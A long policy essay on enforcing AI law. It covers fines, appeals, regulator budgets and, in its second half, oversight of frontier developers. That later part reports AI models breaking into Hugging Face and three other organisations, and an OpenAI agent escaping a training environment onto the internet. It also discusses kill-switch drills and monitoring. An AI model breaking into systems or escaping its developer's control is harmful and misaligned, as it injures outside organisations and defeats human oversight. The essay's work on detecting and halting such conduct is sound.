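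Making a firm pay a fine before its appeal is decided can be unfair, because a small company may go bankrupt before it wins. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the practice in *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), a case about tax penalties, but only within reasonable limits and where the state can pay the money back. A sensible rule would make the fine payable at once and let a judge suspend payment for hardship.

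In March 2025 the Rome court compromised by suspending OpenAI's €15 million fine on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount within 60 days. It cancelled the guarantee when OpenAI won. The order to run a six-month information campaign was suspended automatically when OpenAI appealed. Treating the two penalties differently is reasonable, because a state can refund a fine but can't undo months of radio announcements. Orders that stop a firm from using data or selling a product are also hard to undo, so a judge should be able to suspend them quickly if the firm has a serious case, and refuse if people would be harmed in the meantime.

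### Interest

A guarantee ensures that the money will be there, but it removes little of the incentive to delay. At a fee of 1% a year, a guarantee for €100 million costs about €5 million over five years, while the delay is worth €21.6 million. Charging interest removes the incentive. If the fine grows by 5% a year, the company owes €127.6 million after five years and has gained nothing by waiting.

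The Commission charges a firm that provides a guarantee interest at 1.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate. A much higher rate would punish firms for appealing and make them pay for the courts' delays as well as their own. A legislature could stop the interest after two years if the firm has met all its deadlines.

The state should also pay interest on any part of a fine that it has to refund after an appeal. Deutsche Telekom provisionally paid a €31 million competition fine, which the EU's General Court later cut by about €12 million. In 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission owed the company interest on the refund. An authority with a small budget may hesitate to fine a large firm if it could owe years of interest, so the treasury, which receives the fines, should pay that interest.

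A US federal agency probably cannot charge interest on a penalty while the firm waits for a jury. An order that costs the firm money during that wait starts to look like the SEC's fines, and the FCC's orders survived partly because they carried no interest.

### Deadlines and preliminary questions

Ireland could collect its small fines faster if a fine that isn't appealed within, say, 30 days became enforceable like a court judgment, without a judge having to confirm it. A firm might miss the notice, as Euro Car Parks did when it mistook the CMA's emails for a scam. To reduce that risk, the law can require the authority to deliver the notice in more than one way and allow late appeals with a good excuse.

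Deadlines for the court are harder to enforce, because a legislature can't make judges work faster without paying for more of them. But it can limit how often appeals interrupt a case before it is decided. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine from October 2024, and two years later Ireland's Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal on preliminary issues alone, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Requiring the trial court to decide all the questions together, with one appeal at the end, would avoid some of this delay. The question of which authority is responsible should be an exception, because deciding it early would have saved everyone time in the OpenAI case.

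### Specialist judges and limited grounds

Judges on a specialist tribunal don't need to learn data protection law afresh in each case, and the tribunal's procedure is usually cheaper for a firm without lawyers. Such a tribunal suits AI cases because judges who see the same kinds of evidence repeatedly will get better at questioning it. But a country with ten AI appeals a year can't keep a separate tribunal busy, so it would do better to add AI cases to an existing one. Judges who hear only one regulator's cases may become too comfortable with its way of thinking, so they should also hear other kinds of cases.

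In Europe, the first court has to review everything, but later courts don't, so a second appeal can be limited to questions of law and require permission. The law can also stop a firm from relying on documents that it refused to give the authority. Otherwise a firm could stay silent during the investigation and produce its test results for the first time in court. The restriction on documents hurts firms that had a good reason for not producing one, for example because a supplier held it, so judges need some discretion to make exceptions.

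American law allows narrower review if the firm chooses it. For example, a company that pays an FCC penalty and then appeals gets judges who largely accept the agency's view of the facts. Some members of Congress have proposed letting firms choose more generally between an agency's own hearing and a federal court, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the AT&T ruling arguably supports this. Many firms would probably choose the agency for small penalties because it is cheaper, and they would then have given up a jury voluntarily.

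### Giving up the appeal

A firm that settles usually gives up its appeal, so it has to be free to refuse the settlement. European human rights law limits how much pressure authorities can put on someone to settle. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a butcher accused of overcharging for pork could either pay a modest sum or have his shop closed until his trial, which might have been months away. He paid, and the European Court of Human Rights held that he hadn't freely given up his right to a trial.

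The CMA's settlement discount is far from coercive, but the threat of taking an AI product off the market might not be. A firm may accept any terms if the authority offering a settlement can also suspend its only product. The law should let an authority suspend a product only because it is dangerous, and should bar it from offering to lift the suspension in return for the firm giving up its right to appeal. Before signing, the firm should see the main evidence and have a couple of weeks to take advice.

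## Dividing a fixed budget between registers, audits and complaints

Most new AI authorities will start with a small, fixed budget, so they have to decide early how much to spend on keeping a register, auditing firms and answering complaints. Defending appeals also uses money they could have spent on finding breaches.

| | Register with automatic matching | Random audits with re-checks | Complaints |
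|---|---|---|---|
| **Detects** | Missing and late filings, and filings that contradict other records | Bias, poor testing and false filings | Ignored requests, missing letters and wrong answers |
| **Misses** | Bad conduct behind a complete filing, and firms that appear on no other list | Every firm the authority doesn't draw | Anything applicants can't see |
| **Cost to the regulator** | Software and lists to match against, but little per firm | Thousands of euros per firm | Staff time for every complaint, valid or not |
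| **Cost to firms** | A form and perhaps a fee | Staff time, plus the auditor's bill if the law makes the firm pay | A reply to each complaint |
| **Speed** | Days after the deadline | Weeks per audit, but many years between audits of the same firm | Months, once a queue forms |
| **False alarms** | Exempt firms and mismatched names | Few, if a second auditor repeats some of the work | Many |
| **How firms game it** | File vague or false entries, or claim an exemption | Tidy the records, or hire a lenient auditor if the law lets them choose | Settle quietly with people who complain, or hide the software's role |

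### What staff and audits cost

Few governments have published detailed figures for AI supervision. Colorado budgeted for 0.4 of a post. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the German parliament's budget committee, estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator and its main AI supervisor, needs 35.2 specialist posts. Salaries, equipment and overheads for these come to about €6.6 million a year, or €187,000 a post. Running costs, mostly for IT systems, a test environment for AI companies and a link to the EU database, add nearly as much, at €6.5 million.

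Existing authorities will often have to supervise AI alongside their other work. France's CNIL expects to supervise AI systems used in employment, but it plans to devote half of its 2026 checks to data security. If it carries out as many investigations as in 2025, it will have about 160 left for everything else. Britain's ICO, with 1,050 full-time posts, completed 54 audits and 31 follow-up audits in 2025/26.

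Auditors of hiring software rarely publish their prices. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, reports that Bias Audit USA, the firm he writes for, charges $1,950 for one tool and $3,950 for two or three, and that large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex work. SOMA lists $9,000 for an audit delivered in 21 days. These advertised prices are for the audit New York requires, which is mainly a calculation of impact ratios. An authority that also wanted the auditor to check the employer's letters and records would have to pay more.

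### An authority with €2 million

Suppose an authority has €2 million a year to oversee 4,000 employers that use AI hiring tools, and 1,200 of them are in breach. For simplicity, each of the 1,200 breaks one duty. The table lists the other inputs. Only the number of complaints per official comes directly from a regulator.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints one official closes in a year | 328 | The ICO's estimate that 29 more staff could close 9,500 more complaints |
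| Cost of one post | €125,000 | Assumed. The ICO spent about £101,000 per post in 2025/26 |
| Employers missing from the register | 400 | Assumed |
| Employers breaking a duty that applicants can notice | 500 | Assumed |
| Employers with a hidden breach, such as a biased tool | 300 | Assumed |
| Running the register and buying lists to match | €400,000 a year | Assumed |
| Employers that matching flags | 500, of which 300 are really missing | Assumed |
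| Checking one flagged employer | €200 | Assumed, about a third of an official's day |
| One audit | €8,000 | Assumed, near SOMA's price |
| Re-checks | One audit in ten, at the same price | Assumed |
| Breaches that an audit catches | 90% | Assumed |
| Complaints that reveal a breach | One in three | Assumed. The ICO took informal action in 33% of cases |
| Valid complaints per employer found | Five | Assumed |

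The ICO left managers out of its estimate, so the real number of complaints per post is a little lower. It also based the estimate on the system it used before 2026.

Register matching costs €400,000, and checking the 500 flagged employers costs €100,000. The authority finds 300 breaches for €500,000, or about €1,700 each. Spending the remaining €1.5 million on the register would not find more, because the register can't identify the 800 employers that registered but broke some other duty.

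**Random audits.** An audit costs €8,800 on average, including re-checks, so €2 million pays for 227. About 68 of the audited employers would be in breach, and auditors would catch 61 of them, at about €33,000 per breach caught. The authority would audit a given employer roughly once in 18 years. Re-checks are still worth paying for. Without them the authority could afford 250 audits, but these would find only nine breaches if auditors caught an eighth of them, as auditors in Gujarat did when the plants they audited chose and paid them.

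This calculation favors audits in one respect, because it assumes the authority already has a list of the 4,000 employers. Without a register, the authority would have to ask other employers whether they use such tools.

**Complaints.** The budget pays for 16 officials, who can close 5,248 complaints a year. A third of these complaints reveal a breach. With five such complaints per employer, they identify 350 employers in breach, at a cost of about €5,700 each. None of the 350 has a hidden breach.

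In the combined option, the authority spends €500,000 on the register and divides the rest equally between complaints and audits. Six officials close 1,968 complaints and find 131 employers. The other €750,000 pays for 85 audits. The authority no longer picks employers to audit at random, but scores every registered employer and starts with the highest scores. An employer's score rises if it files late, submits the same figures as last year or reports ratios that look too good for its industry. Complaints also raise the score, after an adjustment for the number of applicants.

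Of the 3,600 registered employers, 800 (22%) are in breach. If using the scores to choose which employers to audit doubles that rate to 44% among those audited, the auditors catch 34 breaches, 13 of them hidden.

| | In breach | Register | Random audits | Complaints | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missing from the register** | 400 | 300 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| **Breach that applicants notice** | 500 | 0 | 26 | 350 | 152 |
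| **Hidden breach** | 300 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 13 |
| **All** | 1,200 | 300 | 61 | 350 | 465 |
| **Money spent** | | €0.5 million | €2 million | €2 million | €2 million |
| **Cost per breach found** | | €1,700 | €33,000 | €5,700 | €4,300 |

The combination finds the most breaches of the four, but the authority would find more if it kept the register and spent the other €1.5 million on complaints alone. It would then find 562 breaches, 97 more than with audits, but none of them would be hidden. In this example, adding audits means giving up about 110 breaches that applicants would have noticed to find 13 hidden ones, so audits make sense only if a hidden breach matters at least eight times as much as an unanswered request. That seems easy to accept for a tool that wrongly rejects thousands of women, but harder for a minor gap in the paperwork.

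### Which assumptions decide the ranking

The least reliable input is the number of complaints, which the calculation puts at more than 5,000 a year. New York's agency had received none when Cornell researchers first studied its law, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and state auditors later counted two. If fewer than about 4,500 complaints arrive each year, the register alone finds more breaches than complaints do, and below about 920, even random audits find more than complaints do. Without a duty to notify applicants, the officials who handle complaints would probably have little to do.

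The register's advantage depends on how many employers fail to register. If only 100 were missing, matching would find 75 of them at about €6,700 each, more than complaints cost per breach. The two methods break even at about 117 missing employers. The register's price matters less. If running and checking it cost €1.7 million a year instead of €500,000, it would still find breaches as cheaply as complaints do.

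Audits would still find fewer breaches than complaints if each audit cost €2,000, which is close to Langley's price. The authority could audit 909 employers and would find 245 in breach, at a cost of about €8,100 for each one. The price would have to fall to about €1,400 an audit to match the 350 employers that complaints uncover. The targeting assumption also has little effect on the total, because the combination would still find 448 breaches if the scores were useless.

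Auditing the software instead of the employer could change the ranking. Suppose the 4,000 employers use 80 products, with 50 employers each, and all 300 hidden breaches come from six of those products. The 85 audits could then test every product once, and on average would expose about 270 of the 300. The combination would find about 700 breaches at under €2,900 each. The same software can be fair at one employer and biased at another, because employers set it up differently and attract different applicants. Even if only half of the hidden breaches came from the products, the audits would still uncover 135, and the combination would find about as many breaches as the register and complaints without audits. Auditing by product requires each register entry to name the product.

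The authority's budget also leaves out what employers spend. If the law made all 4,000 pay for an audit every year, as New York's does for the tools it covers, they would pay €8 million in total at €2,000 per audit, or €32 million at €8,000, which is sixteen times the authority's budget. A law could limit this cost by requiring yearly figures from every employer but audits only from those the authority selects.

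### The nearest real figures

Nobody seems to have measured what it costs to find a breach of an AI duty. The closest comparison is probably Britain's minimum wage, which the tax authority, HMRC, enforced until 2026. The Department for Business and Trade's *National Living Wage and National Minimum Wage* (2025) gives a budget of £31.5 million for 2024/25. HMRC closed 4,800 cases that year and found that the employer owed workers money in around 1,200 of them. That is about £6,600 per closed case and £26,000 per breach, not far from the €33,000 for random audits. The budget also paid for prosecutions, training sessions and millions of emails and text messages, so finding a breach cost HMRC less than £26,000.

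HMRC uses a similar combination of complaints and targeted investigations. It investigates employers that workers complain about, and uses a risk model to pick others based on payroll tax records, information from other agencies and the complaints themselves. Investigations that began with a complaint found underpayment in 44% of cases, compared with 32% for those the model chose. The second figure is lower partly because HMRC deliberately included some employers it considered low-risk, to learn whether those that ignore its advice are more likely to underpay. Even so, investigations that HMRC started itself produced 54% of the money recovered.

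Investigating more cases brings diminishing returns. According to UK government figures, HMRC closed 4,642 cases in 2023/24, 45% more than the year before, but the number that ended with money for workers stayed at roughly 900. An AI authority that doubled its audits should therefore expect to find less than twice as many breaches. The worked example doesn't account for this because it assumes constant rates.

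In 26% of the 2024/25 cases, HMRC couldn't test whether workers had been paid properly, often because the employer kept poor records or had gone out of business. Audits of hiring software would probably have this problem more often, since the vendor may hold the data. The law should make missing records a breach in themselves, so that an audit can still produce a result without them.

### The first three years

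A new authority doesn't know that 1,200 employers are in breach, or even that there are 4,000 to oversee. It has to spend part of its first budget finding out. It also needs money for guidance, penalties and appeals, which the worked example left out. One possible division of the €2 million, using the same prices:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Register and matching** | €900,000 | €500,000 | €400,000 |
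| **Complaints** | €375,000 (3 officials) | €500,000 (4 officials) | €500,000 (4 officials) |
| **Audits with re-checks** | €440,000 (50 audits) | €748,000 (85 audits) | €704,000 (80 audits) |
| **Guidance, penalties and appeals** | €285,000 | €252,000 | €396,000 |

In the first year, the authority opens the register with a fixed deadline and a short form on which each employer names the product it uses. It then compares the entries with job adverts, application pages and vendors' customer lists, and writes to the employers that seem to be missing. A fee of €150 from 3,600 employers would bring in €540,000, more than the register costs to run after the first year.

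Job adverts could help more with this if the law required each one to show the employer's register number. Australia already fines employers for breaches visible in job adverts. The Fair Work Ombudsman issued 358 fines in 2025-26 for advertising unlawfully low pay (*Fines rise after dodgy job ads spruik below-minimum rates*, 2026). The fines averaged about A$370, so an authority copying this approach would need a very quick procedure.

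The authority should choose the employers for its 50 first-year audits at random. If 15 of the 50 are in breach, the true rate probably lies between 17% and 43%. That range is wide, but it is enough for the authority to judge whether breaches are rare or common. The complaint form should open when the audits start.

**Year 2: Targeted audits.** The authority now has a year of filings and complaints to calculate scores from. It chooses about 65 of the 85 audits by score, beginning with products that many employers share, and draws the other 20 at random. Fines for missing filings, the easiest to defend, should start this year. The register will probably reveal far fewer missing employers than in the first year, and its cost per breach found may rise above that of complaints. It should still stay open, because the scores and the random draw both depend on its list.

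In **year 3**, the authority compares the results of its random and targeted audits and moves money accordingly. If targeted audits find breaches no more often than random ones, it should change the scores. If one product accounts for many of the breaches, it should pursue the vendor, where the law allows, before working through the vendor's customers. The first appeals will probably arrive around that year, which is why the last row of the table grows. Letting the authority keep part of its fines would help pay for the appeals. The ICO kept £4.4 million in 2025/26 under an agreement that ties the amount to its enforcement costs, so extra fines don't simply enlarge its budget.

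The 20 random audits should continue even when money is short. HMRC identified 155,000 underpaid workers in 2020/21 and 25,000 in 2024/25. The department attributes part of the fall to better compliance by large employers, which is plausible, but HMRC had also changed which employers it investigated. A small random sample every year would have shown how much of the fall came from a drop in underpayment.

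## Applying the method to developers of the most capable models

The employers in the budget example were numerous, mostly small, and unlikely to cause irreversible harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, differ in all three respects. There are only a handful, so an authority can find them without a register, and most fines are too small to affect the largest of them. The worst harms, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, may be permanent. Complaints help little, because most of the evidence is on the firm's own computers and some of it concerns models that no customer has ever used.

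### Three laws for the same few companies

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice signed by most leading developers adds details such as deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm.

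California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on companies with $500 million in annual revenue (CalMatters, 2025). They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model before releasing it. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the amended version applies from January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
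|---|---|---|---|
| **Who penalises a breach** | The European Commission, by its own decision | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| **Self-proving breaches** | Not notifying the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold; no public summary of training data; no answer to a request for information | No published framework; no report when a model is released | No published framework |
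| **Partly self-proving** | Late incident report | Incident report later than 15 days | Incident report later than 72 hours |
| **Breaches that need judgment** | Inadequate testing, risk reduction or security | Not following the firm's own framework; misleading statements about risk | The same |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

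Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a framework. OpenAI, for example, has published a Frontier Governance Framework written for both SB 53 and the EU's code. Checking whether a developer has kept its promises is much harder. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might have passed the level of risk at which its own policy says it will "halt further development" until it has specified stronger safeguards. One test for that level is whether a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Applying this test requires judging how well defended Hugging Face was and how much guidance the models had.

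OpenAI's policy was voluntary, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This gives them a reason to promise little, because a vague promise is hard to break. The law doesn't prevent this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. In the "enforced self-regulation" that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, the state approves a firm's rules before enforcing them, but SB 53 leaves out the approval.

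The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends this restraint because it leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make. The state could require a firm to state, for each threshold in its framework, how it measures the threshold, what it will do after crossing it, and within how many days. This would add detail without dictating any safeguard.

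### Incidents that nobody has to report

Once an incident is public, an authority can compare its date with the date of the report. But the 15 days in California's SB 53 run from when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident", so a firm that decides an event doesn't qualify won't start counting. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories require an injury or a catastrophe, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. As far as anyone knows it injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California, although it did publish an account.

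A better law would list events that are hard to dispute, such as a model entering another organisation's systems without permission. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), supports prompt written notice to the affected organisation in such cases. This would give the authority a second source of information, because an organisation that discovers a break-in itself can complain that it received no notice.

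California also keeps the reports from the public. People can't obtain them through records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may be redacted, according to CalMatters. The Reason Foundation says the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. With so few developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful will probably identify the company.

### Europe's first requests

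The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it could start enforcing the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that gives a misleading answer or doesn't answer at all, much as the CMA penalised Euro Car Parks for not responding.

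The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about particular incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

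Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these cases. Its duties apply to models on the EU market, and a company can argue that a model still in testing isn't on the market. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that a reportable "serious cybersecurity breach" is one related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as a model copying itself out. It is less clear that this definition also covers a model that breaks into somebody else's computers.

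The Commission has years to settle these questions. Under its draft procedure, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on fining a company, up to a cap of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission had announced no fine against a model developer by early December.

### How large the fines are

Suppose a developer earned $10 billion last year and earns $50 billion this year. These are round numbers, but the leading developers are large and have been growing about that fast. The EU's maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover. The last row of the table uses the penalty in a US Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, which Mills reports as up to $250,000 per violation per day.

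| | Maximum fine | Share of this year's revenue | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | $300 million | 0.6% | About two days |
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | 0.002% | About ten minutes |
| **RAISE Act, repeat violation** | $3 million | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| **Schatz–Warner bill, one violation lasting a year** | $91 million | 0.18% | About 16 hours |

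Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests lets the developer release a model four weeks early, which raises its revenue in those weeks by 10%, or $385 million. Not all of that is profit, but it exceeds the EU's maximum fine, so a fine might not deter the company even if detection were certain. If the Commission decides the case a year later, its maximum rises to 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, and the company has reason to comply once the chance of a full fine is above about 26%. A slow decision can therefore deter a fast-growing firm more than a quick one. California's maximum does not change the calculation.

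The Commission's power over sales is much stronger. If a fifth of the company's revenue comes from the EU, it loses $27 million for each day the Commission keeps its models off the market, so eleven days cost as much as this year's maximum fine. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a company can keep training a model and using it internally after taking it off the market.

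### Why starting at the bottom can be too slow

The enforcement pyramid assumes that the regulator can misjudge a firm once without serious harm. The summer's incidents show how long even the first step takes. In mid-October the AI Office was still asking OpenAI for information about a July break-in. In the meantime, the September agent had got online and stayed there for more than two hours.

A penalty after the event is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a step with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to everybody else is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. A company that cares only about money will therefore spend on prevention as if the danger were a twentieth of its real size.

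Persuasion is still the right first response when a developer submits a framework late or leaves a section out of a report. But when a step could cause permanent harm, legal requirements have to apply before the developer takes it.

### Review before a step

A law can bar a developer from starting a training run, giving its staff access to a new model, or selling the model until it has filed evidence that the step is safe. OpenAI accepts part of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). The paper treats a full "safety case", the evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use, as something to work towards.

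If the developer hasn't produced the document by the deadline, that alone proves the breach. Experts still have to judge whether the document is convincing, but the developer has to wait while they argue. In Ireland, by contrast, companies gain from every year that an appeal lasts.

The drafter also has to decide what happens if the authority doesn't answer. Under EU merger law, the Commission normally has 25 working days for its first review, and if it takes no decision the merger can go ahead. If a medicines regulator doesn't answer, the company can't sell its new medicine. Applied to AI, the merger rule could let dangerous models through when the authority is short of staff, and the medicine rule could let a slow authority stop the industry. One compromise is to let a developer proceed without an answer only if an independent evaluator has already endorsed the safety evidence.

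### Evaluators, auditors and employees

Reviewers who see only what a company sends them can miss a lot. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addresses this by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants every frontier developer to accept "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators.

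Placing evaluators at each developer is affordable because there are so few developers. Six evaluators at each of five companies would make 30 posts. The German parliament's budget committee was given a figure of €187,000 a year per post for AI supervision. At that rate, the 30 posts would cost €5.6 million a year. Paying three times as much to compete with the developers' salaries would bring the total to about €17 million.

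Inspectors who work on site can still miss important information. Dozens of US bank examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion on trades that the bank had not fully reported to the examiners. Evaluators working inside an AI developer therefore need a legal right to see its internal logs, and they should report to the authority, not to the developer.

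Outside auditors raise the same problem of who chooses and pays them. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments require external evaluators, and The Decoder reports that these evaluators would not be allowed to have financial ties to the developer. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, much as random assignment did in Gujarat. In California, Lehane backed two bills that the legislature had passed by September. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence rules.

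Finding independent auditors may be harder than writing these rules, because few people have the skills and the developers hire many of them. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. Barring auditors from working for a developer for a year or two after auditing it would help, though it would make auditing a less attractive job.

Employees know things that neither auditors nor evaluators have asked about. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a November report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. An authority could use such opinions to decide which model to examine first, although they don't prove a breach. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and protects employees whose job is to manage these risks.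 Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, so SB 53's protection should cover all staff and contractors.

### A halt that an inspector can time

An authority may also need a model to stop at once. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival bill, the *AI Emergency Button Act*, would leave control of the switch with the companies. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes all three measures and the September incident that shows why the checks matter.

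OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with the internet, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Employees had to shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping the company's research models. OpenAI reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the output also stops if the system itself fails. An authority could check the 35-second figure by timing a shutdown, without having to judge what makes a model safe.

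The drill should start with an alert and not with an order to stop. In September, nearly all the delay came after the employee had acknowledged the alert, and a fast switch does nothing until somebody decides to use it. A law could set the drill up like this:

1. An embedded evaluator plants a false alert about a running job, at a time the staff don't know in advance.
2. The system's log records when somebody acknowledges the alert, when somebody decides to stop the job, and when the model produces its last output.
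3. The developer passes if the whole sequence takes less than a fixed time, say ten minutes.
4. A developer that fails repeats the drill within a week. If it fails again, it stops training its most capable models until it passes.

This duty does well on the drafting test because it has a date, a number, one responsible company and a log the company must produce. The September response would have exceeded the time limit by more than two hours.

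The drill can't show that a company would stop a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars as readily as a test job. It also covers only computers the company controls. Stan reports that experts doubt kill switches because large models run across data centres around the world, and their developers may not control all of them. Nobody can recall copies of a model that users have already downloaded.

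### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Later that month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Eleven weeks after Amodei's call, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the law outlined in Amodei's November essay. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process. The law would also require embedded evaluators, prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and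 limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

The "speed limit" on self-improvement would require a developer that has trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen put the wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. An evaluator with access to the company's logs could establish a breach by comparing two dates. Deciding whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and therefore subject to the wait, takes judgment. A drafter could avoid most disputes over this by applying the wait to every new frontier model.

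OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit on the same day. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal remains a statement of intent until it includes all three, because without them it doesn't create a duty.

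Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A number is easier to check than a standard such as "reasonable care", but companies calculate perplexity differently because their models split text into different fragments, called tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

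Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 900 units. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and scores 900 ÷ 1,300 = 0.69 per token. The other splits it into 1,800 tokens and scores 0.50. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new transformative capabilities at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, so the first model would seem to have just reached that range and the second to be far past it. An authority could remove this distortion by measuring the error per character. It could also keep the test text secret so that nobody can train on it.

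### Who can afford the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large companies can absorb fixed costs, while the makers of many small custom models can't. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

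The objection is strong for some duties. If audits, evaluators and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% at one that earns $50 billion. A revenue threshold exempts the companies below it, including nearly all makers of small custom models. According to Lawfare, startups still dispute that such thresholds free them from the burden. The threshold also exempts a well-funded laboratory that trains very capable models but has nothing to sell yet. A fee that rises with spending on computing power and pays for the evaluators would suit both cases better.

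A speed limit, such as requiring the leading companies to wait 90 days before using a new model in their research, gives competitors behind the frontier time to catch up. An agreed ceiling on capability also helps those competitors, but once they reach it, no company can overtake another by building a more capable model, and the companies with the most customers keep their customers.

Incumbents could gain more from a weak national law that overrides the states. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law into federal law and stop the states from making their own rules. If Congress also copied California's penalties, the limit would be $1 million per violation nationwide. Anthropic would leave state rules in place unless Congress passes something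 at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal. Quartz (2026) reports that this proposal includes penalties that are tied to a company's global revenue and rise with each repeated violation.
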